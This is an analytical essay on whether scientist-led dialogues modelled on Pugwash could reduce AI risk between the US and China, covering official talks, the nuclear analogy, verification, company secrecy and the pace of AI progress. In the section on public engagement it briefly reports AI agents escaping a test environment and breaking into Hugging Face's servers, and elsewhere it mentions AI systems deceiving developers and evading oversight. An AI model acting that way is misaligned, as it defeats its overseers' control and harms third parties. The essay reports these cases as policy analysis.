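The Brookings dialogue is one of many. Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat, reported in September 2026 that Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, had counted twelve Track II dialogues on AI between China and the West. Kimmel asked seven former US officials and six people from the unofficial dialogues to rate twelve topics for government talks. Both groups thought cooperation would be valuable, but the former officials were much less hopeful. They thought productive talks were more likely than not on only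 two topics, nuclear risk and using new AI models to fix flaws in open-source software. The poll is weak evidence because it covered only thirteen people, mostly Kimmel's own contacts. But the former officials had negotiated with China, and people like them would have to turn the dialogues' ideas into agreements.

### Official talks between the United States and China

The US and Chinese governments first held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The talks went badly, and Hass called the meeting "shambolic". MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, blame a mismatch between the delegations. The US sent technical experts, while China's team included political and foreign policy officials, and the conversation drifted into politics and trade.

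That November, Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) credits the Geneva talks with producing this agreement. MacCarthy and Schonander, however, think each country had already decided on the policy for its own reasons, and that the diplomats negotiated only when and how to announce it. If they are right, the statement was worth having but did not restrain either country.

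Formal discussion of AI risks then stopped for two years. In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to resume it. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a spokesman for China's commerce ministry as saying that the first session took place that September within the two countries' trade negotiations. This was an odd setting, given how the Geneva talks had gone. Later that month, during Xi's visit to Washington, the governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and to hold another round in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the small steps mattered.

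On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) adds that Trump had been reluctant in September to accept new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. The Chinese state news agency's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong 2026), is vaguer. It has Xi calling for coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to stay under human control,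 but mentions no agreement on military decisions. Neither report mentions the November round of the AI dialogue. The two leaders expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

By late 2026 the two governments have a dialogue, an agreement to set up an incident channel, and a principle that one has described more firmly than the other. The channel may not work when needed. Kimmel recalls that when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in 2023, the American defence secretary tried to reach his counterpart on an existing crisis line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

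It is hard to tell whether the unofficial dialogues deserve credit for any of this. On 12 May 2026, just before the Beijing summit, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, Edelman's counterpart in the Brookings dialogue, published a list of narrow subjects on which the two countries could cooperate. It included exchanges on how to evaluate AI safety and a way to communicate about AI incidents, and within six months both were on the official agenda. But Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, proposed much the same two days after Xiao, and the IDAIS scientists had asked for incident reporting in Venice in 2024. When so many people are recommending an idea, its adoption is weak evidence of who persuaded the government, and many of the claims made for Pugwash have the same problem.

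### Pugwash's own work on AI

Pugwash has also taken up AI, mainly through its long-standing work on nuclear weapons. On 13 July 2026 it brought twenty specialists to Rome, from fields including computer science, physics, law and industry, to discuss AI in nuclear forces. Its summary, *Rome workshop on AI and Nuclear Weapons*, gives a range of views and does not claim a consensus.

Much of the discussion was about what human control means. The participants thought a person "in the loop" controls a decision only in name if an AI system selects the information that person sees, frames the options, or leaves no time to think. For real control, decision-makers would need independent assessments and enough time and authority to say no. This is a serious problem for the principle Bessent announced four months later, which a government could satisfy with a signature at the end of an automated process.

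The workshop's fairly modest practical suggestions included better authentication of orders, limits on unannounced software updates, and agreements not to attack nuclear command systems. The participants thought governments should agree early that AI must never make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, even if nobody can yet verify compliance. They also recommended regulating the military uses of AI rather than all AI development, whereas the IDAIS scientists want limits on what developers may build.

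The workshop closely followed the Pugwash method, bringing together a small, mixed group for an exploratory discussion. The assembly that began the next day at Castel Gandolfo, the papal estate outside Rome, was more like the Russell–Einstein Manifesto. Pugwash helped organise the assembly, and Nobel laureates, nuclear experts, religious leaders, and people from the AI industry attended. One of its stated purposes was to raise public awareness, a goal that the early Pugwash conferences soon placed below reaching governments.

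On 16 July the assembly launched the Rome Declaration, which sets out six principles on AI, nuclear weapons and military competition. Pugwash's *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* quotes the signatories as warning of an AI race as dangerous as the nuclear one and rejecting the belief that lasting security can rest on fear, domination or the threat of mutual destruction. Over the previous two days, speakers at the assembly had discussed autonomous weapons and conflicts escalating at "machine speed". Pugwash reports no commitment from any government in response to either event. The workshop's participants encouraged its leaders to hold more such meetings, and they particularly welcomed the participation of people from industry.

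## How far the comparison between nuclear and AI dialogue holds

Writers on AI draw on nuclear history often enough that Hatz (2025) reviewed their work in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for works in English, then checked their reference lists. She included only works that were mainly about AI, engaged seriously with a nuclear case or theory, and made recommendations. The 43 works that met these criteria deal with the early years of a new technology, international security, international agreements, or domestic safety rules.

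Critics of the analogy stress several differences. Nuclear weapons are physical objects with a narrow purpose, and governments controlled them from the start. AI is software with a wide range of uses, private companies lead its development, and it changes faster and is harder to monitor. No event has produced the agreement about AI's dangers that Hiroshima produced about the bomb.

Hatz replies that an analogy can be useful even when the two cases are not closely similar. It can supply concepts, such as deterrence, that help people describe a new rivalry precisely. People can also learn from past failures. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed partly because Moscow thought it would cement the American lead. An AI plan that locks in one country's advantage would probably meet the same suspicion. And because governments once discussed such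 radical ideas seriously, people today can propose equally bold ones without sounding absurd.

This is a good defence of reading nuclear history, but it is a weaker argument for a Pugwash for AI. People who want one are proposing to copy an institution, and Hatz acknowledges that copying a policy directly does require close similarity.

### The case against the nuclear framework

Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, think the nuclear analogy does harm by raising false hopes of stopping AI's spread. They call the non-proliferation system an export cartel, which works only if its members control something essential. Bomb-makers need plutonium or enriched uranium. The nearest equivalent in AI is the advanced chip, but smugglers have taken large numbers of restricted chips into China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and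 better algorithms can partly make up for worse hardware.

They also point out that even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas AI becomes more valuable gradually as its performance improves. They concede that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might change this, but in 2025 they considered the idea ambiguous and unproven. They would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely used technologies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

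Most of this argument does not apply to Pugwash, because scientists can meet without controlling a scarce material. But AI's wide range of uses does affect what they could achieve. The governments that signed the test ban gave up something with almost no civilian value, whereas a limit on AI development could deprive a country of medicines, profits and military power. Scientists would therefore have to persuade far more people than a defence ministry and a head of government.

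### The conditions that helped Pugwash

In his 2023 lecture, Evangelista listed the circumstances that had helped or hindered Soviet and American scientists, and asked whether they held for China. His questions were about nuclear weapons, so applying them to AI extends them beyond his subject.

Parity is a rough balance of strength between two sides. When neither can win by building more, both have a reason to stop. AI lacks this balance because the United States is ahead. Lonergan (2026) reports in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that President Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins". A leader who believes that has little reason to accept limits, and the country in second place will suspect that any limit is meant to keep it there. Still, not every nuclear agreement required parity. The United States had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union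 when the two signed the test ban in 1963. Parity might not make AI safer, either, since closely matched competitors are especially dangerous in one model of technology races in Hatz's review.

The cost of the arms race also pushed Moscow towards restraint. Khrushchev remarked in 1960 that missiles are not cucumbers, because nobody can eat them and a country needs only so many. This pressure seems almost entirely absent for AI, because China's economy is much stronger relative to America's than the Soviet economy was, and AI, unlike a missile, can pay for itself.

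Scientists' access to leaders is more promising. Evangelista asked whether Chinese scientists have the privileged access that Soviet academicians had, and whether China's leaders could act on their advice over the objections of the security establishment. In *International AI safety dialogues*, Guest, Aird and Heide (2023) expect Chinese participants to have closer government ties than Americans on average, and compare this with the Soviet delegations at Pugwash. The IDAIS scientists have also met senior Chinese officials twice. So Chinese scientists probably have access, though nobody outside the Chinese government can say how much influence it gives them when the security establishment disagrees.

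Pugwash also benefited from having little competition. Soviet and American citizens rarely met, so a conference where they could talk for days was unusually valuable. Evangelista noted that Chinese–American contacts are much more extensive, so meetings of arms control scientists are less special. This is even more true of AI, where Concordia AI counted twelve unofficial dialogues with China and the two governments now have their own. Another dialogue would add little unless it brought in people the others cannot reach.

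Disputes over other issues can also hinder cooperation, a problem Evangelista calls "linkage". The Vietnam War, the Soviet invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan, and the treatment of dissidents all hindered nuclear cooperation. He suggested that trade, the South China Sea and human rights in Xinjiang could do the same with China. Such disputes did not always prevent agreement in the Cold War. Nixon signed the ABM Treaty while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam, but that war was not about missile defence. With AI, part of the dispute is about the technology itself. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, describes a warm meeting that November which left disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved. American officials who discuss AI safety with China do so while their government is trying to withhold chips, the key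 component of the technology.

### Whether the public is engaged

Von Hippel adds that American politicians are more likely to listen to scientists when the public is engaged. His examples include fallout, missile defence and the 1980s, when a mass movement called for a freeze on nuclear weapons. In 1986 the Soviet physicist Evgeny Velikhov invited an American environmental group to verify a Soviet pause in testing, and its seismologists set up their instruments about 200 kilometres from the test site in Kazakhstan. A congressman held up their first recording in the House of Representatives, which voted that summer to join the pause. The Senate ended American testing in 1992. The scientists showed that verification was possible, but many voters already wanted the tests to stop.

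At the assembly that issued the Rome Declaration in July 2026, Nobel laureates tried to build a similar movement. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) reports that they called on the public to mobilise before humans lose control of decisions about nuclear weapons. They have a harder job than the campaigners against testing, who could point to strontium in children's teeth. The nearest AI equivalent so far may be an incident that OpenAI disclosed the same month, in which its AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident alarmed specialists, but it gives parents much less reason to protest than strontium did.

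Even a large popular movement would mostly influence the US government. Evangelista found that popular activism had favoured restraint mainly in the United States, and Chinese citizens have much less freedom to protest than Americans.

### Scientists who work for companies

Most Western scientists at Pugwash had university posts, and discussing missile defence did not threaten their employers' profits. The companies that build advanced AI employ many of the people who know most about it. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (Eoin McNamara, 2024) argues that this makes AI's expert communities more aligned with commercial interests than the nuclear scientists on government programmes were.

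It also gives the companies a say in whom these experts talk to. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further details.

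The researchers give a different account. Korbak said that the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, a non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers wrote in their letter that he removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. They also feared that how the company talked about the dismissals had discouraged others from disagreeing openly.

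Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts who is right. But Korbak and Balesni were doing roughly what a Pugwash for AI would ask of its participants, discussing risks with people outside the company. If OpenAI's version is correct, a researcher who follows the rules could still attend, though the company writes those rules, and if the researchers' version is correct, following them may not be enough. Either way, a researcher with a career to protect will hesitate to accept an invitation to meet Chinese competitors.

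Companies also keep secrets even when they invite evaluators in. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. The arrangement was still useful, because METR could publish its main conclusions. But the redactions suggest that a company would let its staff tell a room of competitors very little, even under a rule of confidentiality.

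### What participants can safely discuss

Anthropic's worry applies to any technical dialogue. Guest and colleagues identify three ways leaked insights about building more powerful AI could do harm. Institutions may stop sending people, the most advanced developers may move faster and leave less time for safety work, and more groups, some of them reckless, may acquire the know-how. Organisers can reduce the risk by forbidding technical specifics, inviting people likely to respect the ban, and keeping to conceptual questions. Participants also face a personal risk, because outsiders may think they are helping an adversary.

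A fair amount remains. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, looked for subjects that are worth discussing but unlikely to spread dangerous capabilities or reveal how far a country or company has got. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* includes:

- how developers assess risks, test models and arrange outside audits
- what countries have learned from regulating AI, and which risks need international action
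- red lines that developers should not cross
- ways to keep dangerous AI from spreading, such as norms about what to publish
- how a catastrophic accident or misuse might happen
- some technical safety methods, such as detecting when a system behaves abnormally
- tests for abilities that would help an AI system evade oversight

Most of the list is about rules and risks, which suits the Pugwash method well enough. American scientists could explain why missile defences were destabilising without revealing how to build a warhead. But AI safety research is sometimes hard to separate from progress in AI. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, cites training models on human feedback, which can make them safer but also makes them more useful. An engineer who explains exactly how her company controls its models may therefore help a rival build better ones.

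### Disagreement about the danger

Nobody at Pugwash doubted that a hydrogen bomb could destroy a city, but AI scientists disagree about whether their technology threatens humanity at all. The disagreement extends to the International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations set up to advise it. New Vision's *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026) describes a September event where panel members responded to recent warnings, including one from Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee, who had said AI developers believed the technology could kill everyone within the decade.

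Joelle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace laureate on the panel, thought the debate had swung between killer robots and indifference and was turning into ideology. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel and helped convene IDAIS, distinguished between what scientists know and what they can plausibly extrapolate, and said that experts still disagree about the extrapolation.

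This weakens any joint statement, though not fatally, because a government that dislikes its conclusions can find eminent scientists who reject them.

Scientists in the 1950s disagreed about how much harm fallout did, and Millionshchikov supported missile defence when he came to the talks on it. Private meetings where people can change their minds are more useful when the participants start out disagreeing. Bengio asked for a rational global discussion that includes the uncertainty, which is close to what Pugwash offered.

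### Checking compliance

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that nuclear verification depends on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently. A nuclear test in the atmosphere, for example, scatters radioactive material that other countries can collect. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors used neutron readings to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same from outside. No comparable measurement can yet show that an AI system is harmless. Researchers are studying what happens inside these systems, but their methods do not give evidence that all experts would accept.

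Some works in Hatz's review are more hopeful about checking hardware. One argues that governments could make AI verification about as manageable as nuclear verification if they focus on chips and start developing the methods early. Another supports controls on chips but warns that chips would be harder for inspectors to detect than uranium because they emit no radiation, and that anyone who obtains a finished model can copy it.

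The nuclear powers faced a similar problem in 1963 and banned only the tests they could easily detect. AI negotiators could likewise start with large data centres, or with promises to report accidents, which need less checking. The Biological Weapons Convention shows the danger of going further without verification. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Ken Alibek, a senior defector from that programme cited by Founders Pledge, recalled that the Soviets were sure the Americans were cheating too. Better contact between experts might have corrected that belief, but Pugwash had brought experts on biological weapons together for years and the programme still went ahead.

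### The timing

Eight years passed between the Russell–Einstein Manifesto and the test ban, and about fifteen between the first conference and the ABM Treaty. The test ban dealt with much the same kind of bomb that Russell had described in 1955, so the scientists' arguments still applied.

AI changes much faster than nuclear technology did. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues for METR, 2026) estimates that AI time horizons double about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks, mostly in software, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. At that rate of doubling, time horizons would double about 27 times in eight years, growing by a factor of more than 100 million. In fifteen years they would double 50 times, growing by a factor of about a thousand trillion.

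Those figures are not forecasts, and a trend of this kind is unlikely to last so long. Shorter periods are more informative. Time horizons are growing roughly tenfold a year, and the best public models now manage tasks that take a person up to 27 hours. If the trend held for one more year, they would manage tasks that take nearly seven working weeks. IDAIS let ten months pass between its third and fourth meetings, long enough at the current rate for time horizons to grow about sevenfold. Scientists who agreed on a technical threshold at one meeting could find it obsolete by the next.

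One reply is that the work has already begun. Brookings can draw on seven years of dialogue with Tsinghua, and governments can adapt tools from the Cold War. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) recommends hotlines, notice of military exercises and regular contact between armed forces, all of which can come before a treaty. Al-Sayed's *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (2026) discusses how AI incident reporting could be modelled on the communication centres that Washington and Moscow agreed to create in 1987, while avoiding their limitations.

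Simple measures can be agreed quickly. Washington and Moscow agreed on their first hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. Persuading people can be quick too, since Millionshchikov softened his position on missile defence within a year. Governments took much longer to act, and starting a dialogue early does not shorten that delay. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has already lasted almost as long as the period between the Manifesto and the test ban, and its participants have not publicly named a policy that it changed.

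### Which routes to influence remain

Founders Pledge lists seven ways Track II dialogue could affect what governments do. It has a stake in whether such dialogue works, having funded the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue and recommended funding the organisation behind IDAIS, but it acknowledges the gaps in its evidence. It insists that a dialogue needs some link to decision-makers, through former officials or briefings, and does not recommend funding talks without one.

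Its author thinks a dialogue can have the most influence by making leaders pay attention to a neglected danger. It can do this in several countries at once, for perhaps $100,000 to $300,000 a session, and can reach a closed political system where ordinary lobbying is impossible. China's concentration of power may even help, as it did in the Soviet Union, where a general secretary who liked an idea could impose it on a reluctant military. This argument has been weaker since 2026 because the American and Chinese presidents now discuss AI risk in person, but a dialogue could still direct their attention to particular risks, such as AI systems that deceive their developers.

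Company secrecy damages information exchange more than the other routes. Participants can still describe their governments' intentions and fears, but they can say little about what the newest systems do, and their counterparts would struggle to check what they say. Solving technical problems for busy diplomats, which the charity calls a "diplomatic subsidy", is also harder when the solution depends on a company's secrets or on this year's models. It works better for matters that change more slowly. For example, the Brookings–Tsinghua participants have worked out a shared understanding of terms such as "autonomy".

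Unofficial dialogue has become more useful as support for official diplomacy now that official talks exist. Officials can have an unofficial participant float a proposal before they raise it themselves. The official dialogue is also fragile. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump used the Shenzhen summit to oppose global regulation. A future president may want no talks at all.

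That supports two more of the routes: training experts who understand both countries, and keeping discussions going when governments change. Neither depends on parity or verification, and relationships between experts stay useful longer than technical proposals do. Unofficial AI talks continued when the official ones stopped after 2024.

The last route, passing messages in a crisis, may carry over to AI best. In 2020, according to a former American policymaker whom Founders Pledge interviewed, Chinese officials feared that the United States was about to attack in the South China Sea and signalled this through unofficial dialogues. The message reached the Pentagon, whose leaders called their Chinese counterparts to reassure them. The account of the dialogues' role comes from one unnamed person, but it is more specific than most claims for Track II because it describes a particular message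 that reached people who could act on it. In an emergency over an AI system, however, the people who know what happened would probably be employees of the company that built it. A back channel between professors would be of limited use unless those employees were allowed to talk to them.
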